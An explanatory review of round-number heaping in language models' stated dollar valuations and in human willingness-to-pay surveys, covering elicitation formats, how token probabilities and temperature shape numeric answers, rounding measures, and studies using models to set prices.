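# Round-number heaping and other number artifacts in language models' dollar valuations

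## How a model's dollar answer is produced and how heaping is measured

Round-number heaping is the bunching of numerical answers on a few round numbers. When several hundred people report what they spent on their last holiday, many more say $1,000 than $990 or $1,010. Large language models show a similar pattern when a user asks what something is worth, with answers clustering at $50, $100 and $500. Researchers now treat these answers as measurements of what a model values, and divide one by another to find the rate at which it trades one good for another. Heaping in the answers therefore affects the rate too.

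Suppose a researcher asks a model, "What is the most you would pay to avoid a three-hour flight delay?" and it writes $50. In a fresh conversation, the researcher asks about avoiding a lost suitcase, and the model writes $100. These answers imply an exchange rate of two delays to one lost suitcase. An implied exchange rate is the value of one good in units of another, or, as *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it, how much of one outcome an agent will give up for another. Some methods estimate these rates without using money. *Utility Engineering* (2025) fitted a curve to a model's preferences over different quantities of each good, then calculated how many units of one good matched a given amount of another. By that method, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China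 below lives in Pakistan. People will quote results like this, so it matters how the figures behind an exchange rate are produced.

### Ways of asking

Economists call the amount in the flight question willingness to pay, which is the largest sum a respondent says, or shows by its choices, that it would give for something. The question is open-ended, meaning that the respondent may answer with any figure. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson and Hanemann, 2005), a handbook chapter on surveys used to value goods without a market price, shows how each of the other ways to ask was developed in response to problems with an earlier one.

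The first such surveys, in the 1960s, used a bidding game. The interviewer named an amount, raised it after a "yes" or lowered it after a "no", and stopped when the answer flipped. In 1980 Rowe, d'Arge and Brookshire found that the opening amount had a sizeable influence on the final one. Thayer found no such effect a year later, but the concern remained, and researchers turned to the plain open-ended question. That sometimes drew many "don't know" answers, so Mitchell and Carson handed respondents a card with a list of amounts. Bishop and Heberlein instead asked each person to say yes or no to a single price, which they varied at random. The share of "yes" answers falls as the price rises, and the threshold price is the amount at which that share passes one half. Each answer only places a person above or below one amount, so this method needs far more people.

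| Format | Sample wording | What the researcher gets |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended question | "What is the most you would pay for this?" | Any figure |
| List of amounts | "Which of these is closest to the most you would pay?" | A figure on the list, or one between two of them |
| Yes-or-no offer | "It costs $40. Would you buy it?" | Above or below $40 |
| Choice between options | "A room with a view at $240, or one without at $200?" | The preferred package |

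These formats produce different values even when people answer. Desvousges, Smith and Fisher compared the formats for valuing cleaner water in 1987. A bidding game that opened at $25 gave the lowest values, one that opened at $125 gave the highest, and the open-ended question and the list of amounts gave values in between.

Voting on a stated price and naming a maximum also give conflicting results for models. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) gave six models a published water-quality survey and asked them to advise a household how to vote on a cleanup at a stated yearly tax. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, recommended "yes" in all 600 votes of the first voting round, including those at $3,000 a year. When asked for a maximum tax in an earlier round, it gave median answers of $575 to $1,650, even though that household had a higher income than the one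 in the voting round. One of the two formats must be badly inaccurate. It may be the voting, since Alexander and Kling had not yet swapped the order of "yes" and "no" and a simple bias towards "yes" could explain the result. But the open-ended amounts were also unstable, rising by a factor of 2.8 for Haiku and 2.3 for GPT-4o when the models could reason before answering.

When a model chooses between options, it never writes a dollar amount. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) showed models 240 pairs of hotel rooms that differed in view, floor, price and other features, and accepted only "A" or "B" as a reply. They then used a statistical model to estimate a weight for each feature, and compared the weight on a harbour view with the weight on price to get the view's value in Hong Kong dollars. The method needs a capable model, since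 several smaller ones kept picking the first room regardless of its features.

### From prompt to figure

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens. A word may be one token, and a number may be one token or several, depending on the model. Qwen3-4B, a small open model examined in Huang and Liu's *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), writes 17 as a 1 and then a 7. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

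Multiplying these step-by-step probabilities gives the probability of a complete answer, and the full set of them for a fixed prompt is the answer distribution. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, writes the probability of a number n as

P(n) = Σ_v [ Π_i P(v_i | prompt, v_<i) ] × P(stop | prompt, v)

where v runs over the token sequences that spell n, and the last factor is the probability that the model stops there. The stop matters because "1" is also how "17" begins. With dollar amounts it matters more, since 5, 50 and 500 all begin alike. Suppose a model writes one digit per token, and after the dollar sign puts 0.6 on a 5 and then 0.9 on a 0. If it stops at that point with probability 0.7, the answer $50 has probability 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.38. If instead it adds another 0 with probability 0.2 and then stops with probability 0.9, $500 gets about 0.10. A tenfold difference in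 stated value hangs on one step.

A reply is a single draw from this distribution, and the temperature setting changes the draw. Say three one-token answers are possible: $50 with probability 0.45, $100 with 0.35 and $75 with 0.20. At temperature 1 the software draws in just those proportions. At 0.5 it squares each probability and rescales, which lifts $50 to about 0.55 and cuts $75 to 0.11. At zero it always takes the likeliest next token, a rule known as greedy decoding, and the answer is $50 every time. (For answers of several tokens the rescaling happens at each step, so squaring the final probabilities would give the wrong result.)

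A researcher who ran this model a thousand times at temperature zero would get $50 every time and might conclude that nearly all of its probability is on $50, although more than half is on higher amounts. Huang and Liu warn that a repeated greedy answer does not by itself show that the probability is concentrated. Greedy answers can also differ between machines. When Ansari ran the same models on two machines with different number formats, the top answer matched in 117 of 125 greedy runs. In the other eight, the top two answers were nearly tied and their order switched.

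*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule for selecting one token is the same formula as the conditional logit, the standard economic model of choice among a few options. When the reply is a single letter, as with the hotel rooms, the language model's internal scores therefore correspond to utilities. An open-ended dollar answer of several digits can't be interpreted this directly.

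A base model is trained only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests. Chat assistants are instruction-tuned. A base model may follow the flight question with another question instead of a price, so experimenters include a few worked examples in the prompt to get a number. The two kinds of model can have very different answer distributions. In all 15 pairs that Ansari compared on requests for a random number, the tuned model spread its probability less evenly than the base model.

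### Heaping and prominent numbers

Roberts and Brewer (2001), in *Measures and tests of heaping in discrete quantitative distributions*, say that heaping occurs when respondents prefer some set of numbers, such as multiples of 5, simply because of the features of that set. This definition includes a cause, which is still an open question for models. It is therefore safer to use "heaping" only for the pattern, in which a few figures appear as answers much more often than the figures next to them.

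Converse and Dennis (2018), in *The role of "Prominent Numbers" in open numerical judgment*, define prominent numbers as the powers of ten, their doubles and their halves (1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and so on). $25, $75 and $250 are therefore round but not prominent. Each prominent number is 2 or 2.5 times the one before, so the dollar gaps between them grow while the ratios stay about the same. Converse and Dennis conjecture that people who must turn a vague magnitude into a number turn to these numbers first. Professional stock traders favour them too, according to the McIntire School of Commerce's *Pick a Number, Not Just Any Number*.

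Heaps form on the figure a respondent states, which may not be the figure the analyst cares about. In *LLM-SAA* (2026), respondents said how much extra they would pay for an upgraded product over a base price of 44 Philippine pesos, and they favoured extras ending in 0 or 5. Their total willingness to pay therefore bunched on amounts ending in 4 and 9. Model-generated answers bunched in the same way.

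### An index of excess rounding

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, had OpenAI models divide the savings of 1,000 invented clients among 20 investment products, and noticed that the percentages were nearly all multiples of 5. They measured the tendency with the index

b = (p − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20)

where p is the share of whole-number answers divisible by 5. For GPT-4o, when it had to search the web first, p was 0.96, so b = 0.76 / 0.80 = 0.95. Without the search every percentage was a multiple of 5 and b was 1. The newer GPT-5.4 models, with search, came down to between 0.54 and 0.61.

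The formula can be derived by supposing that a fraction b of answers always lands on a multiple of 5 and the rest fall evenly on all whole numbers. The share of answers on multiples of 5 is then p = b + 0.20(1 − b), and solving for b gives the index. A value of 0.95 therefore matches the pattern expected if 95% of answers were forced onto multiples of 5 and 5% were spread evenly, but it does not identify which answers a model rounded. Zero means no excess of multiples of 5, and a respondent who avoided them altogether would score −0.25.

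The baseline is 20% because exactly one of any five consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 5. It suits whole numbers spread evenly over a range, and it works well enough when frequencies change only slowly from one number to the next. Portfolio percentages roughly qualify, but they must add up to 100, so if all but one are multiples of 5, the last must be too.

An index based on multiples of 5 is unsuited to dollar amounts that range from the price of a coffee to the price of a house. If a model values one house at $412,000 and another at $387,500, it gives three or four significant digits, but the index is 1 because both figures are divisible by 5. The index counts $1 and $2 as unrounded, although they are prominent numbers. The share of multiples of 5 expected without rounding also depends on how the amounts are distributed. If small amounts are more common than large ones, with each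 whole-dollar figure n appearing in proportion to 1/n, only about 14% of unrounded answers between $1 and $100 would be multiples of 5.

A better measure here compares a figure with its neighbours. Suppose that among 1,000 answers, 180 are exactly $100 and another 40 fall on the twenty other whole-dollar figures from $90 to $110. The neighbours average two answers each, so $100 is 90 times as common. For $1,000, the comparison would use figures from $900 to $1,100 in steps of $10, to keep the range and steps in proportion. *Statistical tests and measures for the presence and influence of digit preference*, a US Forest Service paper, aims to estimate how many responses at a figure are due to number preference. If the neighbours' average shows how common $100 would be without that preference, the number would be about 178 of the 180. That average is slightly too high, because $90, $95, $105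 and $110 are also round and attract extra answers.

### Three readings of "$100"

A tall heap at $100 still leaves open what put it there.

A model may answer $100 because the value is exactly $100. Fees, fines and gift cards often come in that amount, and a model that values a $100 gift card at $100 has answered precisely. Similarly, a smoker who finishes one pack of twenty cigarettes a day and reports smoking twenty has not rounded. Rounding does not distort the ratios between such answers.

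A round answer may also come from a vague underlying value. Beaman, Vaske and colleagues describe how imprecise recall produces heaps in survey answers, including answers about money spent on hunting and fishing licences, and how these heaps can push means and totals up or down. The precision of such an answer depends on its rounding interval, the range of underlying values that would all be reported as the same figure. For someone who rounds to the nearest ten, $100 covers $95 to $105. For someone who picks the nearest prominent number, it covers $75 to $150. The answer looks the same in both cases. *A statistical approach to address the problem of heaping* reports that rounding in self-reported incomes usually does not happen completely at random, so an analyst cannot dismiss it as noise. An exchange rate calculated from such answers is still informative, but only to within a range.

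The last possibility is that the model writes $100 out of habit, whatever the value or without any value to report. Models clearly do have favourite numbers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) records a tuned model that answered 42 in 78% of 200 requests for a random whole number from 1 to 100, a task that involves no valuation. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model answered 37 in 52% of calls. But 42 is not round, so this is no evidence that $100 is one of these favourites.

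Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models how sure they were of their answers to test questions, on a scale from 0 to 100, and between 89% and 97% of the reports were multiples of 5. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on only 79% of those. Dai and Wang interpret the most common figure as a token-level default. When they changed the scale to run from 0 to 73, at least 71% of each model's reports were still multiples of 5. The gap between Gemini's confidence and its accuracy is weaker evidence for a default, because overconfidence alone would also produce it. The reports also ranked right answers above wrong ones 74% to 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, which habit alone would not explain. One answer can evidently reflect both habit and a vague value, and the habit may have several causes. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does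 Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) lists number frequency, rounding conventions and the way models split numerals into tokens as separate reasons to experiment with scales.

The three readings predict different answers when the question changes. If avoiding a delay is worth exactly $100 to a model, it should agree to pay $99 to avoid it and refuse to pay $101, and a longer delay should raise the figure. If the value is vague, the answer would stay at $100 through small changes in the delay and then jump to $200, while yes-or-no offers might reveal a threshold somewhere in between. If the model says $100 out of habit, it would give that answer for a delay of one hour or of ten, but the habit might weaken when the question is asked in yen. Human surveys, requests for random numbers, experiments on digits and yes-or-no offers each provide part of the evidence for telling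 the three readings apart.

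## Round numbers in human willingness-to-pay surveys

When health economists ask patients what they would pay for treatments that have no market price, a large share of the answers are round numbers. Whynes, Philips and Frew (2005), in *Think of a number… any number?*, examined the answers of more than 3,000 people across three studies. Most gave one of a few prominent numbers, although they could have chosen from a range of amounts. Researchers had already seen people fall back on such numbers when a precise estimate seemed too hard to make, or not worth making. Whynes and colleagues took the pattern as a hint of hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would pay in a survey and what they would actually pay.

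Covey and Smith (2006) replied the following year in *How common is the 'prominence effect'?*. They noted that nobody had previously reported the effect in willingness-to-pay research and described it as a finding about payment scales, which are printed lists of amounts. In several further surveys, they again found an excess of prominent numbers, but it was not statistically significant.

The two results may not conflict, because the same tendency can be statistically significant in a large sample but not in a small one. If half the amounts a researcher prints on a payment scale are prominent numbers, about half of the answers would be prominent even if people chose blindly. Suppose 36 of 60 people pick a prominent number. That is 60% against an expected 50%, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time, so the result would not be significant. If 3,000 people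 answered and the share was again 60%, the gap would be eleven standard errors wide, and chance could not plausibly explain it.

The expected share of prominent numbers also depends on how much the good is worth. Four of the ten whole-pound amounts from £1 to £10 are prominent (£1, £2, £5 and £10), but only three of the ninety from £11 to £100 are. A survey about a cheap test will therefore produce many prominent numbers even if everyone answers to the exact pound. Comparing how often people answer £10 with how often they answer £9 or £11 avoids this problem, but a payment scale allows this comparison only if the card lists those neighbouring amounts.

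### What a payment scale does to the answers

An open-ended question avoids the problem of the printed list, but fewer people complete it. *A comparison of two methods for eliciting contingent valuations of colorectal cancer* (Whynes, Frew and Wolstenholme) compared the two formats in a randomised survey about bowel-cancer screening, with about 2,800 responses. The payment scale had a higher completion rate and drew higher amounts. The difference in amounts was probably modest, because Frew's doctoral thesis, *Willingness to Pay for Colorectal Cancer Screening* (2003), which includes the same study, describes them as broadly similar. In a later study with a different range of printed amounts, Frew found some evidence that the range on the card affects the average answer, an effect called range bias.

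Having to choose from a list of amounts also causes some rounding. *The impact of the design of payment scales on the willingness to pay for health gains* reports an experiment in which 1,015 people valued health gains on one of two scales. One scale had 23 amounts up to €500, and the other had 16 amounts up to €2,500. If both started at zero, the average step was about €23 on the first and €167 on the second, with wider steps towards the top of each. Someone who valued the gain at exactly €1,130 would have had to choose a listed amount instead, whether or not they preferred round numbers.

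The respondents in that experiment marked both the highest amount they would pay and the lowest amount they would not pay. The gap between the two marks gives some idea of how unsure a person is, but even someone with an exact value has to leave a gap of at least one step.

### A treatment the respondents knew

If people round because they know little about the good, patients who have used a treatment for some time should round less. In *Sensitivity to scale of willingness‐to‐pay within the context of menorrhagia*, Sanghera, Frew and colleagues (2016) surveyed women in a British trial of treatments for menorrhagia, or heavy menstrual bleeding. They asked each woman the most she would pay per month for her current treatment. The payment scale ran from £0 to £500, and she could write in a higher amount. Fifteen women gave no amount or objected to the idea of paying, which left 70.

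Of those 70, 31% (about 22 women) chose £10 and 16% (about 11) chose £20, so these two figures account for nearly half the sample. The women could give other amounts, since the lowest answers in two of the subgroups were £6 and £8. All of them had lived with both the condition and the treatment, so unfamiliarity with the treatment can't be the main explanation. Sanghera and colleagues suggest that putting a price on the treatment was still difficult, or that people tend to round.

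They also asked the women to explain their amounts, and 69 did. Of the 107 reasons, 37 were about what the women could afford and 30 about how well the treatment worked. Only eight mentioned difficulty naming a price, and one described the amount as arbitrary or a guess. Sanghera and colleagues conclude that the women were considering the value of the treatment. But the answers about affordability allow another reading of the heap at £10, because £10 is an exact answer from a woman who has set aside that round sum each month for her health.

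The amounts did respond to how much each woman had improved, as measured by a questionnaire about her symptoms and daily life:

| Improvement in score | Women | Mean amount | Median amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 21 | £16.29 | £10 |
| 26–50% | 14 | £20.86 | £10 |
| 51–75% | 24 | £23.38 | £20 |
| Above 75% | 11 | £63.09 | £20 |

The mean rises at every step, while the median stays at £10, moves to £20 and stays there. Vague values would produce roughly this pattern. The evidence is weak, because the groups are small and made up of different women, and exact budgets of £10 and £20 would produce the same medians. The overall correlation between improvement and amount was statistically significant but small, at 0.27.

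The mean is most sensitive to how the few people with very high values round, because the gaps between prominent numbers are widest at the top. One woman answered £500, which contributes £7 to the overall mean of £27. If she had said £200, the next prominent number down, the mean would have dropped by more than £4. If all 22 women who said £10 had meant £12 and said so, the mean would have risen by only 63p.

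### Open-ended answers about traffic

Round numbers also appear when respondents have no list to choose from. *Multi-country willingness to pay study on road-traffic environmental health effects* (Istamto, Houthuijs and Lebret, 2014) reports an online survey of more than 10,000 people in the United Kingdom, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain. Half answered questions about air pollution and half about noise. One question asked for the most they would pay each year, for the rest of their lives, to prevent traffic noise from causing 100 extra cases of poorer reading per 10,000 children.

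Istamto and colleagues used open-ended questions to avoid anchoring, in which a figure shown in advance influences the answer. The trade-off was an uneven distribution, because respondents tended to answer in multiples of five, ten or a hundred and skip the amounts in between. Istamto and colleagues list this as a drawback of the format but say it did not interfere with their aims.

The questionnaire offered "I don't know" as an answer, and between 47% and 56% of respondents chose it, which is another sign, besides rounding, that they found the question difficult. Because people with no amount in mind could choose that answer, those who did name a figure were presumably surer than the rest, but they still tended to round.

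More information did not reduce the share of "don't know" answers. When the question described the health effects of air pollution only in general terms, 48% answered "don't know". When respondents were told in a second question that halving emissions by 2030 would add half a year to average life expectancy, the share rose to 56%. The second question also covered one effect instead of several, so the added numbers may not fully explain the increase. Still, knowing the size of a health effect is clearly a separate problem from knowing what it is worth in euros.

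Anyone counting round answers has to count them in the currency in which people gave them. In the traffic survey, Istamto and colleagues converted answers into euros where necessary. At a rate of €1.20 to the pound, a heap of British answers at £20 becomes a heap at €24, which does not look round.

### Exact and inexact cues

After their exchange in 2005 and 2006, the two teams ran an experiment together and published it in 2007. They gave people numerical cues before a valuation question and varied how exact the cues were (£23, for example, is more exact than £20). The results supported their three hypotheses: more exact cues would make the task feel easier, people who saw more exact cues would give more exact amounts, and people who found the task harder would state lower amounts.

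More exact cues led to more exact answers, even though seeing £23 instead of £20 gives a respondent almost no information about what a treatment is worth. Some of the precision in survey answers therefore comes from the questionnaire, so a single answer of £20 or £23 does not show whether the respondent knows the value to the nearest pound.

The link between difficulty and amount could be a more serious problem for anyone using the averages. If exact cues make the task feel easier, and people state higher amounts when it feels easier, then the style of the printed numbers could change the average as well as how round the answers are. A statistical correction for rounding would miss the change in the average because it treats the underlying value as fixed.

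### Why people round

Respondents may round because they are unsure of the value, because precision is not worth the effort, because a round figure signals an approximation, or because the question is hypothetical and their answer has no consequences. Most of the evidence that helps distinguish these explanations comes from outside willingness-to-pay surveys, and much of it concerns inflation forecasts.

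Dovern and Glas (2025), in *Uncertainty and rounding in expectation surveys*, asked people why they had rounded. Their data come from a Bundesbank survey in which German households assign probabilities to different ranges of inflation over the next year. In the sample, 92% of households used only multiples of 5. Asked for their main reason, 41% said the rounded values were their actual expectations, 24% had wanted to simplify their answer, 7% had wanted to save time, and 14% said they were uncertain.

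People may not know why they round, so these self-reports are only tentative evidence for the effort explanation and against the uncertainty one. Dovern and Glas also measured how widely each household spread its probabilities over the possible inflation rates. Households that rounded more had a wider spread on average, so rounding does go with uncertainty. But households that gave uncertainty as their reason had almost the same spread as those that gave other reasons, when reliable self-reports would have shown a wider one. The answer given by the 41% is more credible, since their spread was somewhat below average.

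Rounding also depends on the question's format. Only 11% of the same households gave a multiple of 5 when the survey asked for a single inflation forecast. The share is lower partly because inflation forecasts are usually small numbers, and few small numbers are multiples of 5. Still, the difference means that one question isn't enough to classify a person as someone who rounds.

Experiments give firmer evidence that uncertainty causes rounding. In *Uncertainty causes rounding*, Ruud, Schunk and Winter (2013) varied the difficulty of a colour-detection task. When they increased the uncertainty, people's beliefs became more spread out and their answers became rounder. In *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys*, a trial registered in January, Dovern (2026) argues that the literature still lacks a causal study of subjective uncertainty. That seems too strong given the colour experiment,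 but the trial would test something closer to an ordinary survey, by giving people information about inflation and checking whether their forecasts become less round.

McMahon, Petersen and Rholes (2026), in *Rounding Up*, collected more than 17,000 inflation forecasts from people who were paid for accuracy. They varied how volatile the simulated economy was and how the central bank communicated. The actual and perceived complexity of the environment both made forecasters less certain and more likely to round. Perceived complexity had the larger effect, accounting for 58% to 86% of the rounding depending on the forecast horizon and the statistical model. In a separate consumer survey, people rounded less the longer they had taken part.

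It is hard to tell how much of this rounding comes from uncertainty and how much from effort. A more complicated task makes people less sure of the answer and a precise answer harder to work out, and practice reduces both problems. Paying for accuracy makes effort more worthwhile, but McMahon and colleagues' forecasters rounded anyway. To isolate effort, an experimenter would have to change only the reward. For willingness to pay, the experiment with exact cues comes closest. It made exact answers easier to produce without telling people much about the good, and they gave more exact answers. This suggests that effort is at least part of the explanation, although some respondents may just have copied the style of the numbers they saw.

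Someone forecasting inflation is uncertain about a number that will eventually be known, whereas a patient valuing a treatment may have no exact value to be uncertain about. Smith (2007), in *The role of 'reference goods' in contingent valuation*, surveyed 135 Australians about health benefits and showed some of them another good for comparison. The results suggested that people arrive with a "ball-park" figure, which the comparison then challenges. The study was small, with about 34 people for each of four versions of the survey, but it fits the idea that a round answer reflects some underlying value, even if a vague one.

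Even the rough amount people say they would pay may change when they are asked again. In *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, a study designed with prominent numbers in mind, participants first chose a payment scale and then bid within it. When they took the survey again, 40% chose a different scale, so those participants were uncertain about more than the last digit of their bids.

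According to the signalling explanation, a round answer communicates that the figure is approximate. "About a hundred" and "a hundred" mean much the same in conversation, while "ninety-seven" implies that the speaker has worked it out. *Numerical Feedback Roundness Affects the Choice of the Self vs. Others* reviews evidence that people interpret numbers this way. Negotiators who make precise offers seem better informed and receive counteroffers closer to the amount they named. Someone who does not know what a treatment is worth would then have a good reason to avoid a precise figure such as £97.

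But this evidence is about listeners and does not show that survey respondents round in order to be understood. A better test would keep the question the same and change who reads the answer. Replacing the written number with a mark on a line would not be enough. *On the round number bias and wisdom of crowds in different response formats* predicts less rounding with such a scale, but Converse and Dennis would expect that without the signalling explanation, because a mark on a line spares people the step of turning a vague magnitude into a number.

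People may also care how a precise figure makes them look. In *Beliefs and social behavior in a multi-period ultimatum game*, players made choices about dividing 50 shekels, and at least 82% of the choices ended in 0 or 5. Eleven of the 51 whole amounts from 0 to 50 end in 0 or 5, so the share would be about 22% if players chose evenly. With that baseline, the index of excess rounding from the previous section is about 0.77. Some of the excess comes from the equal split of 25 shekels, which players may choose because it is fair. For the rest, the experimenters suggest that round numbers are easier to think about and that haggling over single shekels might seem small-minded. A patient who offers £10 instead of £9 for a treatment may similarly worry about seeming petty.

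People also round when real money is at stake, so the hypothetical nature of the survey question, which Whynes and colleagues originally suspected, cannot be the only cause. Bloomfield, Chin and Craig (2024) list studies that found a bias towards round numbers in trading of stocks, options, municipal bonds and cryptocurrency. Institutions are much less likely than individual investors to trade at whole-number prices. Both groups trade with real money, so something else must explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that institutions can process more financial information and so work out a more precise price.

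Rounding alone is therefore poor evidence of hypothetical bias. Real stakes might still reduce rounding, but the trading studies can't settle this, because a trader chooses a price with the market in mind and a patient states a personal maximum. A direct test would ask two groups the same question about the same good and make one group pay what they say. If the paying group gave fewer prominent numbers, the hypothetical nature of the question would be part of the cause of rounding. If it gave just as many but at lower amounts, hypothetical bias would be affecting the size of the answers, and rounding would not have indicated it.

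## Language models that state prices and divide money

Asking customers what they would pay for a new product takes time and money. *LLM-SAA* tests a cheaper method, in which a language model answers in the customers' place and the company charges the price that would earn the most based on those answers. Real customers tend to round, so a model that imitates them well should round too. A researcher who wants to know what the model itself values would see the same rounding as a flaw.

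### Why demand drops at 64 pesos

The human data come from an auction in the Philippines. Participants bid how much more they would pay for an upgraded cocoa product than for a basic one with a market price of 44 pesos. The winner paid only the second-highest bid, a rule under which nobody gains by bidding less than their true maximum. One upgraded product was Bohol, named after the island where the cacao grows. The prompts for the models included descriptions of the products, the range of bids (0 to 100 pesos) and a request for an extra amount. Some prompts also described a customer to imitate, including age group, income and taste in chocolate.

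To choose a price, the company needs the survival curve, which shows the share of customers willing to pay each price. If people's maximums were spread smoothly, the curve would fall gradually. A heap makes it drop vertically, because everyone in the heap stops buying as soon as the price passes their shared maximum.

For Bohol, the human curve and the model's curve both drop sharply at many of the same prices. These prices end in 4 or 9 because each bid is added to a base price of 44 pesos, so a bid of 20 gives a total of 64 and a bid of 25 gives 69.

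These drops matter for pricing because of how profit depends on the curve:

profit per customer = (price − unit cost) × share of customers willing to pay that price

The share of customers who would buy stays the same between two drops, so the company can raise the price as far as the next drop without losing anyone. The most profitable price is therefore always at least one customer's stated maximum. Suppose that 20 of 100 customers would pay up to 54 pesos, 50 up to 64 and 30 up to 94, and that each unit costs the company 20 pesos.

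| Price (pesos) | Buyers | Total profit (pesos) |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | 100 | 3,400 |
| 63 | 80 | 3,440 |
| 64 | 80 | 3,520 |
| 65 | 30 | 1,350 |
| 94 | 30 | 2,220 |

Setting the price one peso too low costs the company about 2% of its profit, but setting it one peso too high costs 62%. A model whose answers heap on the same totals as people's answers is likely to recommend exactly 64, while a model that estimates the average well but spreads its answers smoothly could easily recommend 66.

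### Does the rounding improve the price?

*LLM-SAA* scored each method by the profit its price would earn from the human bidders, as a share of the best possible profit. The scores below are averages over six upgraded products.

| Source of the answers | Average score, unit cost 0–32 | Worst score, unit cost 0–32 | Average score, unit cost 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one reply per customer | 92% | 85% | 61% |
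| GPT-4o, 25 customers per reply | 89% | 70% | 67% |
| Random amounts from 44 to 144 pesos | 72% | 58% | 67% |
| 20 real bidders | 94% | 84% | 86% |

At low unit costs, GPT-4o did about as well as a sample of twenty real bidders. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Large 3 had similar averages, from 89% to 95%. But GPT-4o's answers did not match the overall distribution of bids. The cumulative shares of model answers and human bids differed by an average of 42 percentage points at the price where the gap was widest, compared with 35 points for the random amounts. When GPT-4o produced 25 amounts in one reply, the gap shrank to 33 points, but the worst-case score got worse.

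Something other than overall closeness must have helped, and *LLM-SAA* attributes most of the gain to answers that end in 0 or 5. The matching drops in the curves make this plausible, but the comparison with random amounts doesn't establish it, because those amounts differ from the model's answers in size as well as in roundness. If customers' maximums were spread evenly from 44 to 144 pesos, the most profitable price would be halfway between the unit cost and 144, or 72 to 88 pesos for the lower range of costs. If most people bid less than 28 pesos extra, those prices would lose most customers even if nobody had rounded.

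A direct test would shift each of the model's answers by a random one or two pesos and then choose the price again. That would remove the rounding but leave the typical amount almost unchanged. If the score then fell most of the way to 72%, rounding would explain most of the difference.

Rounding also did not help at high unit costs. When costs ranged up to 100 pesos, GPT-4o's average score was 61%, below the score for random amounts. *LLM-SAA* explains that at high costs a price has to be very precise to earn anything. Too little variety in the model's answers may add to the problem. Suppose a model answers 64 pesos for all 100 customers in the example above. At a unit cost of 20 pesos, these answers lead to the right price. At a cost of 60, they still lead to a price of 64, which earns 320 pesos, while a price of 94 would earn 1,020 from the thirty customers willing to pay the most.

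Using the bids as the standard also assumes that each bid is the exact point at which a person stops buying. Someone who bid 20 pesos extra may have had only a rough idea of the value, and might still pay 66 pesos in a shop. If so, the drop at 64 would exist in the auction data but not among shoppers, and the model would get credit for reproducing a measurement error.

### Narrow answers and round answers

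*LLM-SAA* compares crowds, so a model can do well without predicting what any particular person would pay. *Pay What LLM Wants* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested predictions for individuals, using answers from 522 Koreans in their thirties. Each person answered 65 questions about their background, education and taste in the arts. They then said whether they would attend a concert and an art exhibition at the regular price, whether they would attend if they could choose the price, and, if so, how much they would pay. GPT-4o and two open models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, received each person's profile and answered the same questions about attendance and price in Korean.

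The human amounts varied widely, while the models' amounts clustered at a few prices. When Choi and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers in the conversation with the person's real ones, the clustering became stronger and accuracy rose. Qwen's share of exact matches went from 10% to 34% for the concert and from 4% to 24% for the exhibition.

Choi and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of showing the model real answers, though one that reduces variety. But the models may not have become any better at judging individuals. Qwen matched 33.74% of the concert amounts with two prompt designs and 33.99% with two others, and Llama matched 33.74% with one. These percentages would correspond to 138 and 139 matches among 409 people. Two models that judged people individually would be unlikely to produce such similar totals so often. A simpler explanation is that each of these runs gave nearly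 everyone the same amount, which about a third of the people had also named. If so, the accuracy came from matching the largest heap in the human answers.

Some of the difference in variety comes from the experiment's settings. Choi and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero, so a model could name the same amount for all 522 profiles even if it put more than half of its probability on other amounts. People with similar profiles also differ in ways that the 65 questions miss, so their answers vary in ways that no model could reproduce from the profiles.

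Wadi and Fredette (2025), in *A Monte-Carlo Sampling Framework For Reliable Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured how much a model's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. They asked 16 models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic for their maximum willingness to pay for six Amazon products with list prices between $42.49 and $64.99. The prompt gave the product's title but no price. They aimed to collect 100 answers to each version of the question, at a temperature above zero. They summarised the spread with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Dividing by the mean allows comparison between cheap and expensive products. If answers average $50 with a standard deviation of $10, the coefficient is 0.20.

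The coefficients ranged from 0.00 to 0.44. Wadi and Fredette tested two versions of Meta's Llama 4, and seven of the twelve coefficients for those versions were 0.00. A coefficient of 0.00 to two decimal places means practically every answer was the same. If 99 answers were $50 and one was $45, the coefficient would round to 0.01. A hundred identical answers would also be good evidence that the model puts nearly all its probability on one figure at that temperature, because a figure with a 97% probability would come up a hundred times in a row only about 5% of the time.

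A coefficient of 0.00 still does not mean that the repeated figure is round. The list price of the coffee pods was $57.31, and a model that gave exactly that price every time would have no spread and no rounding. The reverse is possible too, as these invented sets of 100 answers show:

| Answers | Coefficient of variation | Multiples of $5 |
|---|---|---|
| All $57.31 | 0.00 | 0% |
| All $50 | 0.00 | 100% |
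| 20 each of $48, $49, $50, $51 and $52 | 0.03 | 20% |
| 50 each of $50 and $100 | 0.33 | 100% |

Neither study gives the individual dollar amounts needed to measure rounding. Wadi and Fredette report means, standard deviations and errors relative to list prices. Choi and colleagues describe clusters at "specific price points" without naming the amounts. One cluster might be at the regular ticket price, since the first question asked about it. In the Amazon experiment, a heap at $49.99 would suggest that a model had picked up shop prices, which often end in 9, while a heap at $50 would suggest rounding.

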